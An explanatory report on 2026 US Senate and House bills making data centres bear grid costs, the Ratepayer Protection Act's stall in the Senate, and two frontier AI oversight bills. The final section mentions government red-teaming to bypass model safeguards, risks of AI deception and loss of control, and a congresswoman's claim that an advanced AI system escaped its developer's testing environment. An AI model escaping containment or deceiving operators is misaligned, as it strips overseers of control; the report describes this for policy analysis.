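Four Senate bills introduced in 2026 would require data centres to pay for costs that other customers now share. Two of them have similar names, but the GRID Act would take data centres off the electricity grid, while the GRID Savings Act would set the terms for connecting them to it.

- The *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or GRID Act, covers data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it as S. 3852 on 11 February. The Energy Department would run it.
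- The *Power for the People Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers data centres above 50 megawatts. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, introduced it as S. 3682 on 15 January, and the U.S. House of Representatives has had a companion bill since April. FERC would enforce most of it, and the states would handle the rest.
- The *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers any site above 50 megawatts, whether it is a data centre or a steelworks. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it as S. 4559 on 18 May. FERC would enforce it.
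- The *Guarding Ratepayers from Increased Demand-costs Savings Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or GRID Savings Act, covers any new or expanded non-residential site of 150 megawatts or more. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced it as S. 5199 on 30 July. FERC would enforce it too.

The average data centre proposed in 2024 was 300 megawatts, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Leads New Bill to Ensure Americans Aren’t Footing the Bill*. A typical new project would therefore fall under all four bills, but only the GRID Act would cover a 30-megawatt site.

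None of the four bills appears to have got past committee by early December. The Senate referred the GRID Act and the bills from Van Hollen and Schiff to its Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. All four will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

Heinrich's bill is probably the most likely to return soon. He is the senior Democrat on that committee, and before the election he promised to make the bill a top priority if he became chair, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* (2026).

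### Taking data centres off the grid

The GRID Act would bar new data centres from using the grid. Starting 180 days after the bill became law, all their energy, including backup power, would have to come from their own plants or other sources separate from the grid. The bill would exempt sites that federal agencies own or run.

Existing data centres would have ten years to make the change. Until then, each would need a Zero Rate Effect Certificate from the Energy Department, renewed every year. The department would study the site's effect on connection costs, capacity charges and wholesale prices, and grant the certificate if it found the site would not raise other customers' rates. An owner whose site did raise them could still qualify by paying "Rate Effect Credits" that cancel out the increase.

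The invented data centre from the previous section costs each of 500,000 households $14.40 a year through a grid upgrade and $50 through higher wholesale prices. Its owner would owe about $32 million a year in credits for those households alone. Running without a certificate would cost the owner at least $365 million a year, because the minimum fine is $1 million a day.

The study would be the hard part, because the department would have to estimate how much each site raises electricity bills, every year, and researchers still disagree about how much data centres have raised them across whole states. A single 20-megawatt site may have no measurable effect on the price in PJM's capacity auction, even if hundreds of them together raise it a lot. The bill includes no method for handling that case, so the department could certify all of them.

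The ten-year deadline could raise some electricity bills, because the GRID Act has no exit charge and other customers would have to cover a departing data centre's share of the grid's fixed costs. In the example, each household would pay $9.60 a year more for the upgrade but would probably avoid the $50 wholesale increase, so it would still be better off. Households would be worse off in a region with plenty of spare power, where the data centre was not pushing up wholesale prices.

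The bill would also burden projects already under construction. Only data centres in operation count as existing, so one that opened a year after the bill became law would need its own power supply, even if the utility had already built a line to it.

### Who would pay for a grid upgrade?

The other three bills leave data centres on the grid and change what they pay for it. Suppose the data centre needs the same $120 million network upgrade.

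Schiff's bill would give FERC a year to write a rule making large customers, including data centres, pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades that engineering studies assign to them. The payments would be non-refundable, and customers could not deduct them from later bills. Customers would also pay the ordinary rates for using the grid.

Van Hollen's bill covers less. It would make a data centre pay for local transmission upgrades that would be unnecessary "but for" the data centre. That leaves out big regional lines, and it might leave out an upgrade that the utility would have needed in a few years anyway. The utility and the data centre's owner could argue at length about whether such an upgrade would have been needed without the data centre.

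For the remaining costs, including power plants and the low-voltage local network, states would only have to consider a separate class of rates for data centres under Van Hollen's bill. They would have a year to begin and two years to decide. The suggested terms include minimum charges, longer contracts and larger deposits, but a state could adopt none of them. States that have already considered something similar would not have to do so again.

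Under Heinrich's bill, a data centre would pay the full cost of anything built only for its own use, such as the cable to its fence. It would also pay up front for upgrades to the wider network, but would get that money back as credits on its transmission bills. If it paid $120 million for those upgrades and its transmission charges were $12 million a year, the credits would cancel the charges for ten years, ignoring interest. Other customers would have to cover those charges instead.

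This makes the bill weaker than its publicity suggests. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay for Grid* (2026) presents it as a way to make big users pay for their upgrades. They would make the first payment, but might not bear the final cost. Heinrich himself says only that families should not have to "fully subsidize" the infrastructure, which leaves room for them to subsidise part of it. The outcome would depend on FERC, which could adapt its crediting rules for large customers.

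### New power plants

A data centre can push up wholesale electricity prices even if it pays for all the wires it needs. Schiff's bill deals with this most directly. Before connecting to the grid, a large customer would have to guarantee new generation that can deliver power to its site when needed. The customer could build a plant, pay someone else to build one or arrange a network of smaller sources such as home batteries. The bill would also stop existing plants from switching their output to a data centre if this left other customers short and nobody replaced the lost power.

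The customer would also have to sign a binding agreement to cut its demand when the grid operator asked. A data centre could do this on a hot afternoon by running on batteries or moving some of its computing to another region. If it could reliably cut demand at the busiest hours, the grid would need fewer power plants to serve it.

Schiff's office overstates the effect of these policies when it says they would eliminate bill increases for households, because bills also rise for other reasons and a new gas plant for a data centre adds to the demand for gas. But requiring companies to bring new power protects against higher wholesale prices much more than requiring them to pay for power lines.

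Van Hollen's bill turns similar ideas into incentives. FERC would require grid operators to set up a separate queue for data centres and give priority to those that bring their own low-carbon power, use clean backup and meet labour standards. A data centre that did none of this could still connect, but it might wait longer.

A grid operator could use the queue to delay or refuse a data centre if connecting it would probably make electricity less affordable for others. In PJM, where capacity is short, this might apply to almost any large data centre. If the operator rarely used this power, the wholesale problem would remain largely unsolved.

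Van Hollen's office cites estimates that data centres in PJM led to $7.7 billion of local transmission upgrades in 2024 and 2025, and over $21 billion in capacity costs across three auctions. His bill has a binding payment rule for the transmission upgrades but relies on a mix of incentives and discretion for the larger capacity costs.

Under Heinrich's bill, bringing new power would be optional. FERC's rules would let a large customer connect together with its own plant or batteries, or accept a flexible connection with limits on its use. It could also choose to pay for a major regional line in exchange for the right to use the new capacity. That might appeal to a company in a hurry, but a company could still buy all its power from the market.

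### Customers who leave or never arrive

Heinrich's bill is stronger on this problem. It would require a large customer to provide financial security, such as a bank guarantee, to protect others if its project did not go ahead or perform as planned. If the developer cancelled after the utility had built the $120 million upgrade, the utility could draw on that security instead of charging households.

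Schiff's bill would use deposits, milestone payments and penalties for withdrawing from the queue, which should discourage developers from proposing the same data centre in several places. The non-refundable payment for upgrades also helps, but FERC could let a customer spread it over many years as a surcharge. If the customer went bankrupt in the third year, households might still have to cover the rest.

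Unbuilt data centres can also raise prices when grid operators include them in demand forecasts, as has happened in PJM's auctions. Schiff's bill would let operators count a large site in a forecast only if the site could prove its commitment, for example with a signed contract. However, each operator would need to apply the rule to only one of the categories of forecast it uses. PJM could apply it to a long-term planning forecast and leave the forecast used for its capacity auction unchanged, unless FERC required otherwise.

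### Labour conditions

The GRID Act would require a project labour agreement for every new off-grid power source. This is a contract with unions that sets pay and conditions for a construction job. Under Schiff's bill, labour standards are optional, but projects that meet them would move up the queue, as would projects with battery backup. Van Hollen's bill would give priority only to data centres that meet both its labour standards and its energy conditions. Heinrich's bill has no labour conditions.

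### A reporting bill and a moratorium

The Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act (S. 4213) is much milder than the four cost bills. It would require operators to report each year on the energy and water use of every data centre of 25 megawatts or more. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in March, and the Senate referred it to the same energy committee. Federal law requires no such reports today, according to *As Utility Costs Rise, Durbin Introduces New Legislation To Bring Transparency* (2026), from Durbin's office.

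Companies would pay $20,000 a day for negligent violations of the federal reporting rules, according to LegisLetter's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). State regulators could use the reports when they set rates, but the bill would not make anyone pay for a power line.

The strictest proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate), from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including those already under construction. The ban would cover sites of any size that develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.

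The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share the industry's wealth and ensure that new data centres do not raise electricity bills. A law on electricity costs alone would not restart construction. One of the laws would also have to end the ban explicitly.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When she and Sanders announced the proposal in March, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

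A moratorium would stop new data centres from adding to demand, but it would not make existing ones pay more. It could also leave customers with some costs, such as the cost of a power line that a utility had already built to a half-finished data centre.

### How the bills compare

The table shows how far each bill would address the three ways a data centre can raise other customers' utility costs. "Closed" means that the bill would remove most of the added cost if regulators enforced it.

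| Bill | Shared grid upgrades | Customers who leave or never arrive | Higher wholesale prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRID Act, new sites | Closed: no grid connection | Closed: no grid connection | Mostly closed: sites still compete for fuel and turbines |
| GRID Act, existing sites | Closed while certificates work | Open: no exit charge | Closed while certificates work |
| Power for the People Act (Van Hollen) | Partly closed: local transmission only | Mostly open: states need only consider protections | Partly closed: priority for new power, and operators may refuse a site |
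| Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act (Schiff) | Closed: customer pays 100% | Mostly closed: weaker if customers pay over time | Mostly closed: new power and flexible demand required |
| GRID Savings Act (Heinrich) | Partly closed: credits return the cost of network upgrades | Mostly closed: financial security | Open: new power is optional |
| S. 4213 (Durbin) | Open | Open | Open |
| Moratorium (Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez) | Closed for new sites only | Open for half-built sites | Closed for new sites only |

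Schiff's bill blocks the most ways of passing costs to other customers when data centres stay on the grid. The GRID Act goes further for new sites but would cost their owners more. Apart from the GRID Act, the cost bills deal mainly with new connections, so they would do little about increases that customers already pay.

### Would off-grid power cost more or pollute more?

The GRID Act started an argument among AI and energy interests within a week. The argument began with a post by Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026).

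Off-grid power would probably cost more in total, because an isolated data centre needs its own spare generators instead of sharing a grid's spare plants with millions of other customers. A 100-megawatt site might install three 50-megawatt generators to keep running if one failed. Its owner would pay for 150 megawatts and could not sell the spare 50 to nearby customers when they were short of power. Under Schiff's bill, a plant beside a data centre could stay connected to the grid and sell its surplus.

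The best reply is that the company would pay for those extra generators, and the bill is meant to protect households. The Texas model by Zhou and colleagues is some evidence that on-site power helps them.

But households would not be completely protected from higher costs. While gas turbines are scarce, each one sold to an off-grid data centre is one that a utility cannot buy. More demand for gas can also raise the cost of running the plants that serve everyone else. The bill therefore cannot deliver the "guarantee" in the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) that data centres will not raise consumer prices.

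The effect on emissions depends on what power the data centre would otherwise have used. Gas will often be the easiest choice for a site that runs all night without a grid connection. That could produce more emissions than drawing from a grid with a lot of nuclear or wind, but less than drawing from one that burns coal. The GRID Act requires off-grid plants to obey existing environmental law but sets no carbon limit. Van Hollen's bill is the only one of the four that ranks data centres by the carbon intensity of their power.

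### Would Congress be taking over state rate-setting?

Schiff's bill rules out FERC authority over retail rates and would collect the cost of upgrades through a separate federal charge. Van Hollen's would leave retail rates to the states, although its federal queue would also cover data centres that connect through a local utility. Heinrich's would give FERC clear authority over how the largest customers connect to interstate transmission lines, but would exempt the main Texas grid.

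The GRID Act sets no rates, but it would override more state policy than the other bills. In coverage collected in the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *ICYMI* (2026), Peskoe said many states protect their utilities' monopolies by requiring new customers to buy all their electricity from the local utility. He was discussing Schiff's bill, and thought its requirement that data centres bring their own power was generally feasible. A data centre could meet that requirement by paying its local utility to build a plant. Under the GRID Act, the utility could still own the plant but not connect it to the grid.

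Supporters of federal rules can point out that states cannot solve the whole problem alone. Official consumer advocates in Maryland, New Jersey and Delaware back Van Hollen's bill. Bob Jenks of the Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, a consumer group, says the bill would let advocates "go further than state policy allows". This is decent evidence that ratepayers in these states want federal help, but the advocates argue before the state commissions and do not represent the commissions' views.

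### Is it fair to charge data centres more than other customers?

A 60-megawatt data centre and a 60-megawatt factory can need the same power line and put similar pressure on wholesale prices. Van Hollen's bill would put the data centre in a special queue and protect the factory as part of "organic load growth". The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination between customers, so a data-centre owner might challenge the different treatment in court.

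The bill tries to prevent that challenge by declaring that separate queues are not unduly discriminatory. That declaration is only a sense of Congress, so the bill's order to FERC to create the queues would matter more. Courts usually follow a specific new instruction from Congress over an older general rule.

Another practical reason to treat data centres differently is that so many want to connect at once that together they could overwhelm the grid, even if no single one strains it more than a factory does. This argument is stronger in PJM than in regions with plenty of spare power, but Van Hollen's bill applies to both.

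Schiff and Heinrich avoid the problem by covering any customer that is large enough, so their bills could also make a new factory more expensive to build. Some people who want technology companies to pay might not want that. Heinrich argues that large customers should follow the same basic rules as new power plants, which have had to pay for connection upgrades for two decades.

In the coverage that Schiff's office collected, an industry representative said companies were committed to paying their "full cost of service" and were working with Congress to write this into law. But a company can support that principle and still object to Schiff's version. If nearby towns also benefited from a $120 million upgrade, the data centre would pay the towns' share as well as its own. Heinrich's credits would relieve it of the towns' share, but they would also return money for the part of the upgrade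 that only the data centre needed.

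## Why did a data-centre bill pass the House 417 to 3 and then stop in the Senate?

Both chambers voted on a weaker cost bill while the stronger ones stayed in committee. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act as H.R. 9340 on 18 June 2026, with Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, as its first cosponsor. It passed the House 90 days later and stalled in the Senate two weeks after that.

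House Democrats mostly accepted the bill as a first step, but Senate Democrats rejected it as too weak, at a time when passing it would have helped a Republican senator in a very close race.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 June | House energy subcommittee | Approved by voice vote |
| 21 July | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Approved 52 to 0 |
| 16 September | House floor, under suspension of the rules | Passed 417 to 3 |
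| 17 September | Senate, request for unanimous consent | Blocked by one objection |
| 30 September | Senate, cloture on the motion to proceed | Failed 57 to 43, with 60 needed |

### What would the bill require?

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, or PURPA, has a list of standards for electric utilities in its section 111(d). State regulators must examine each standard but do not have to adopt it. The Ratepayer Protection Act would add a 22nd. The text that committee leaders put forward in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), has these terms:

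- A utility must set a large-load customer's rates so that the customer bears the "full, incremental cost" of any upgrade its demand makes necessary, whether to power plants, long-distance lines or the local network. This holds even if the customer ends its contract.
- Before making the upgrade, the utility must get a contribution or financial guarantee from the customer to cover the cost.
- A large-load customer is a data centre with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site. Only those that request or sign an electricity contract after the bill becomes law would count.

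Under these strong terms, the data centre in the invented example from earlier sections would pay all $12 million a year for its grid upgrade, and its owner would still owe the money if the site closed.

But states would only have to consider the standard. A state commission would have a year from the bill's enactment to open a case or set a hearing date, and two years to reach a decision. PURPA requires a public hearing before the decision, and the commission could reject the standard if it gave its reasons in writing. Utilities that no state commission regulates, such as many city-owned ones, would go through the same process and decide for themselves.

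The bill would also excuse many states from doing even this. A commission would be exempt if the state had already adopted a comparable standard, the commission had already held a proceeding on one, or the legislature had already voted on one. The text does not require the legislature's vote to have been in favour.

Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who chairs the energy subcommittee, said that many states, including Ohio, already had special tariffs for data centres (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026). The bill might therefore have changed little in Ohio, even though Ohio senator Jon Husted became its main champion in the Senate.

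The standard would also do little about wholesale prices, because it covers upgrades, not higher prices in PJM's capacity auction. A data centre would have to pay for a new power plant built to serve it if the local utility owns its plants. But households whose utilities buy power at auction would probably still pay the higher price, even if their state adopted the standard in full.

### What have earlier duties to consider achieved?

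Congress has used this method for nearly half a century, with mixed results. The original 1978 list included time-of-day rates, which charge more when the grid is busy. Some utilities introduced them, but four decades later most American households still paid the same price at all hours. In 2005 Congress added net metering, which credits customers for the solar power they send to the grid. Most states eventually offered it, but many had started before 2005, so it is hard to know how much the federal duty contributed.

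The first standard on the 1978 list was that each group of customers should pay rates that reflect the cost of serving it, and the new standard is a more specific version of that idea. Regulators have broadly accepted the principle for decades but still argue about which costs a particular customer causes, so a state that adopted the new standard could expect similar arguments about what "incremental" means.

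A duty to consider an idea can force it onto the agenda of a commission that would otherwise have ignored it, but is much less likely to change the mind of a commission that dislikes it. Analysts at the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way, as more states adopted tariffs for large customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

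Congress has a constitutional reason for asking states only to "consider" standards. The Supreme Court upheld PURPA by five votes to four in 1982, partly because the law left states free to reject its standards. In later cases the court held that Congress cannot order states to regulate on its behalf. If senators had changed "consider" to "adopt", the courts might have struck the requirement down. A mandatory rule would have to bind companies or utilities directly, for instance through FERC, as Martin Heinrich's GRID Savings Act would.

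### How did the bill get through the House?

Frank Pallone of New Jersey is the senior Democrat on the full committee. At the June meeting where the subcommittee voted, he called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres and described the pending bills as "not nearly enough", according to PYMNTS's *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action* (2026). Castor said halting all development was not practical. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, warned that a moratorium would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

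Pallone supported the bill anyway. He and other Democrats called it a good first step, and Doris Matsui of California called it "a no-brainer", according to E&E News' *Committee sets vote on data center, grid bills*.

The committee then changed who would have to pay. When Evans introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) in June, it covered any non-residential customer of 100 megawatts or more, which could include a steelworks. Just before the committee's markup in July, its leaders limited the bill to sites that use electricity mainly for computing. Davidson (2026) noted in *House committee narrows data center energy bill* that the change might lead to lawsuits, since technology companies had argued for the same treatment as other large users.

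The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, had supported the original bill but objected to the new one. Its president, Josh Levi, said the change would leave Americans exposed to the costs of growth in other industries. He has a point, since a new steelworks can raise electricity bills just as a data centre can. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America endorsed the change, which spared their members.

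The committee approved the narrower bill 52 to 0 on 21 July, but several Democrats complained that it was too weak, more than two months before their Senate colleagues blocked it. "We are not doing what this moment demands of us," said Paul Tonko of New York. Pallone said the bills before the committee did not go far enough to make data-centre owners pay for the demand they create.

By 10 September the bill had 42 cosponsors, 35 Republicans and 7 Democrats, according to the policy tracker PRIA. Twenty-five of them had signed on since 17 August, which suggests that members wanted to be listed as cosponsors before the floor vote and the election.

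House leaders brought the bill up under a fast-track procedure on 16 September, and it passed 417 to 3, CBS News reported in *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The procedure allows no floor amendments, so Democrats who wanted a mandatory rule had to choose between this bill and no bill.

### How did the Senate stop it?

*Ratepayer Protection Act Rejection Raises Cost Questions* (Jones, 2026) reports that Husted had introduced a companion bill, S. 5028, on 16 July. It fell under the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, whose Republican chair, Mike Lee of Utah, had said in June that data-centre legislation was not a priority. Lee told reporters in July that he had not been following the bill.

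On 17 September, the day after the House vote, Husted asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent. Heinrich objected because states could ignore the standard, and asked the Senate to pass his own bill instead. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected to Heinrich's request and called his actions "Democrat obstruction", according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

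Each party had now blocked the other's bill. Moreno's objection is weak evidence that Republicans did not want a mandatory rule. Heinrich's bill was only seven weeks old, and unanimous consent would have passed it without debate, so even a senator who liked the general idea could reasonably have objected.

Majority leader John Thune said that returning to the House bill would depend on how quickly the Senate finished other business. He brought it back on 30 September, just before senators left to campaign, but the cloture vote fell three short of the 60 needed. All 53 Republicans voted to take up the bill, as did four Democrats: Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, and Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

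### Did Democrats block the bill to deny Republicans a win?

Thune said that, given the House vote, it was hard to see any motive other than a wish to deny Republicans "another win in an election year".

The best evidence for this is that House Democrats knew about the bill's weakness and still voted for it. Two weeks later, the Senate voted on whether to take up the same bill, which had the same weakness.

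Senate Democrats could also have let debate begin and still blocked the bill later, because Republicans would have needed 60 votes again to end debate on the bill itself. Before that vote, Democrats could have pressed for an amendment to make the standard binding. Thune might have prevented a vote on the amendment, since a majority leader can fill all the available amendment slots, but Democrats did not try.

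Democrats had an electoral motive. Husted was running against Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator who had attacked his support for data centres. Roll Call ranked Husted as the most vulnerable senator, and the forecaster Inside Elections rated his race and Evans's as toss-ups. *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, described Husted as trailing. Democrats needed a net gain of four seats to control the Senate, and a signing ceremony in October would have helped Husted keep his seat.

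The House vote is weaker evidence than Thune suggested, though, because a no vote achieves less in the House. House Democrats had enough votes to defeat the bill under the fast-track procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority. But Republican leaders could then have brought it back under a special rule and passed it with a simple majority, and Democrats would have gained only a vote that their opponents could attack. In the Senate, 41 members can block a bill if they stay united. Democrats who thought the bill inadequate could therefore sensibly vote for it in the House and against it in the Senate, where refusing might lead to a better offer.

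An amendment would also have delayed the bill, because the House would have had to approve the new text and its members had already gone home to campaign. Husted told colleagues that if the Senate passed the bill unchanged, it would go straight to the president. So Democrats had to choose between a weak law before the election and a chance of a stronger one after it. Waiting would have made little difference to households, because states would have had until autumn 2028 to decide on the standard.

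According to Reuters, Republicans took up the bill at Husted's request and also hoped that voting on it would improve their prospects in November. They had good reason to expect the bill to fail. ClearView's analysts had said in mid-September that the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the election, and Heinrich had already objected to it on the floor. Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Republicans of holding a vote they knew would fail to score political points.

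Republicans lost the vote but could still use it against Democrats. *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans from data center energy* (Boudreaux, 2026) reports that John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Senate Republican, posted afterwards that Democrats had stood in the way of relief and that Americans "won't forget it".

The senators' own races explain only some of the votes. Ossoff was up for re-election and voted yes, perhaps partly to avoid this kind of attack, but Hassan and Warnock also voted yes and neither was on the ballot. Of the prominent opponents, Heinrich was not on the ballot and Dick Durbin of Illinois was retiring. Both had a reason to care about Husted's race because their party had a chance of winning the Senate, but their stated objection was also a reason to vote no, and the votes alone cannot show which mattered more.

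### Would the bill have done nothing?

Schumer called the bill "toothless". Durbin agreed that data centres should pay for the upgrades they need, but said the bill "does nothing to establish this requirement".

Durbin is right about the text. The bill alone would not require any data-centre owner to pay anything, though supporters in both parties often implied that it would. Guthrie said it would "ensure that data centers pay their own way". Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks July 21 2026*, told the committee that under the bill "the data center pays for its own upgrades". The Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak's *Fedorchak applauds committee passage bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) describes it as directing utilities to make data centres cover their full costs. Evans himself said the bill "ensures" that the companies behind new demand pay for the infrastructure they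 need. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Congressman Gabe Evans’ Bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act Passes Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026) also refers, more accurately, to standards for states "to consider".

Husted made the strongest claim, telling the Senate that the bill was the only available way to lower electricity prices. Nothing in its text would lower what anyone currently pays for electricity. At best, the standard would prevent some future increases in states that chose to adopt it.

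The bill would still have some effect. A commission that had never considered the question would have to hold a hearing, where consumer groups could argue for the standard, and explain any refusal publicly. That might matter in a state where data centres are new and regulators have not yet adapted to them.

The standard is also tougher than Heinrich's bill in some respects. It would make data centres pay for new generation, which his bill leaves optional, and would not return the cost of grid upgrades to them as credits. If most states adopted the standard, it could protect households from upgrade costs better than Heinrich's binding bill, which Democrats preferred. But judging by the record of PURPA's earlier standards, it is more likely that only the states that already have such tariffs would act, in which case Heinrich's bill would do more.

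Durbin also called the bill a "Big Tech distraction". Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition had all supported the original version, which would make sense if they expected it to cost them little. But Google and Microsoft had already promised in the White House pledge to pay these costs, and the bill would write parts of that pledge into law. The label also fits the final bill less well than the original, since the coalition objected to how the bill was narrowed.

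A better argument against passing a weak bill is that it could make a strong one less likely, because members could then tell voters that they had dealt with the problem. Something similar had already happened in June, when Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, suggested that a recent FERC order on AI's electricity demand made legislation less urgent. But Josh Hawley, who introduced the much stricter GRID Act, wanted Congress to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act before it allowed more data centres. He evidently did not think a weak law would rule out a strong one.

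### What has happened since the Senate vote?

Thune does not appear to have given Democrats another vote on the bill by early December. If they had voted for it after the 3 November election, that would have supported his account, because blocking it could no longer deny Republicans an election-year win. Democrats also had a new reason to wait, because they had just won both chambers and could advance a stronger bill of their own from January.

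If the bill lapses on 3 January and someone reintroduces it, the House Energy and Commerce Committee will by then have a Democratic chair. The chair would probably be Pallone, because a committee's senior Democrat usually takes over when control changes. He supported the bill while calling for a moratorium.

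## What would the frontier oversight bills require of AI developers?

The two main bills on frontier models would bind the companies that build them, unlike the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would bind only state regulators and utilities. Both frontier bills carry fines that can reach $1 million a day.

S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers take part in federal testing before they release a model. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers publish safety information and, if they are large enough, hire outside auditors, but it would not require a federal test before release.

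S. 2938 sets no standard that a model has to pass, though it sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt a model in an emergency. In November and December 2026, members of Congress proposed stronger plans than either bill.

### Testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

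The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A company's duties begin when it takes steps to start the training run. They also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system, so a small firm that reworked a large open model could have the same duties as the original developer. The department could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

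Each developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the department needed for it. That could include:

- the system's code
- the data used in training
- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
- the software that runs the model
- details of its design and training

The weights are the most sensitive item, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The bill provides for classified testing but does not specify how the department should protect the weights.

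Department testers would try to bypass a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would. They would estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, deception of its operators and loss of control. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include any behaviour contrary to instructions, such as a chatbot writing 600 words when asked for 500. This breadth matters less than it might because the definition determines what testers measure, not which models are banned.

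Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, including by publishing the weights for free. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A company that refused to cooperate would owe it even if it never deployed the system.

After the tests, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The developer would not have to follow the recommendations. It might not have to wait for the report either, since the bill does not explicitly require testing to finish before release. The department could argue that taking part in the programme includes waiting for the results, but a developer would have good reason to resist that reading because the bill sets no time limit for the tests.

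The bill would mainly gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, and it would update the plan every year. The plan would recommend safety standards, certification and licensing. It would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest whether a new agency should be in charge. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". These proposals would take effect only if Congress passed another bill.

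The first plan would be based on little evidence. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, it would have only nine months to test models and write its recommendations.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, had worked on the bill with him. The two based it on a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, released seven weeks earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

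Another cosponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. She called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. It divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier must also meet all the duties of the tiers below.

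| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Added duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass on regular risk summaries; register; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

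A developer has to reach both figures to enter a higher tier. An independent start-up that had spent $20 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit, however capable its model was. The bill counts affiliates together, so a rich company could not avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a subsidiary.

### What would developers have to disclose?

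Developers would have to publish the report on each new model, which the industry calls a model card, by the time of release. It would have to describe the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. Nobody would have to approve the report. Developers could not knowingly mislead readers. They could black out trade secrets and details that threatened security if they sent the government the full version.

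The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that occurs because the model helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A million small frauds that together cost more than $1 billion would probably not count, because they are not a single incident.

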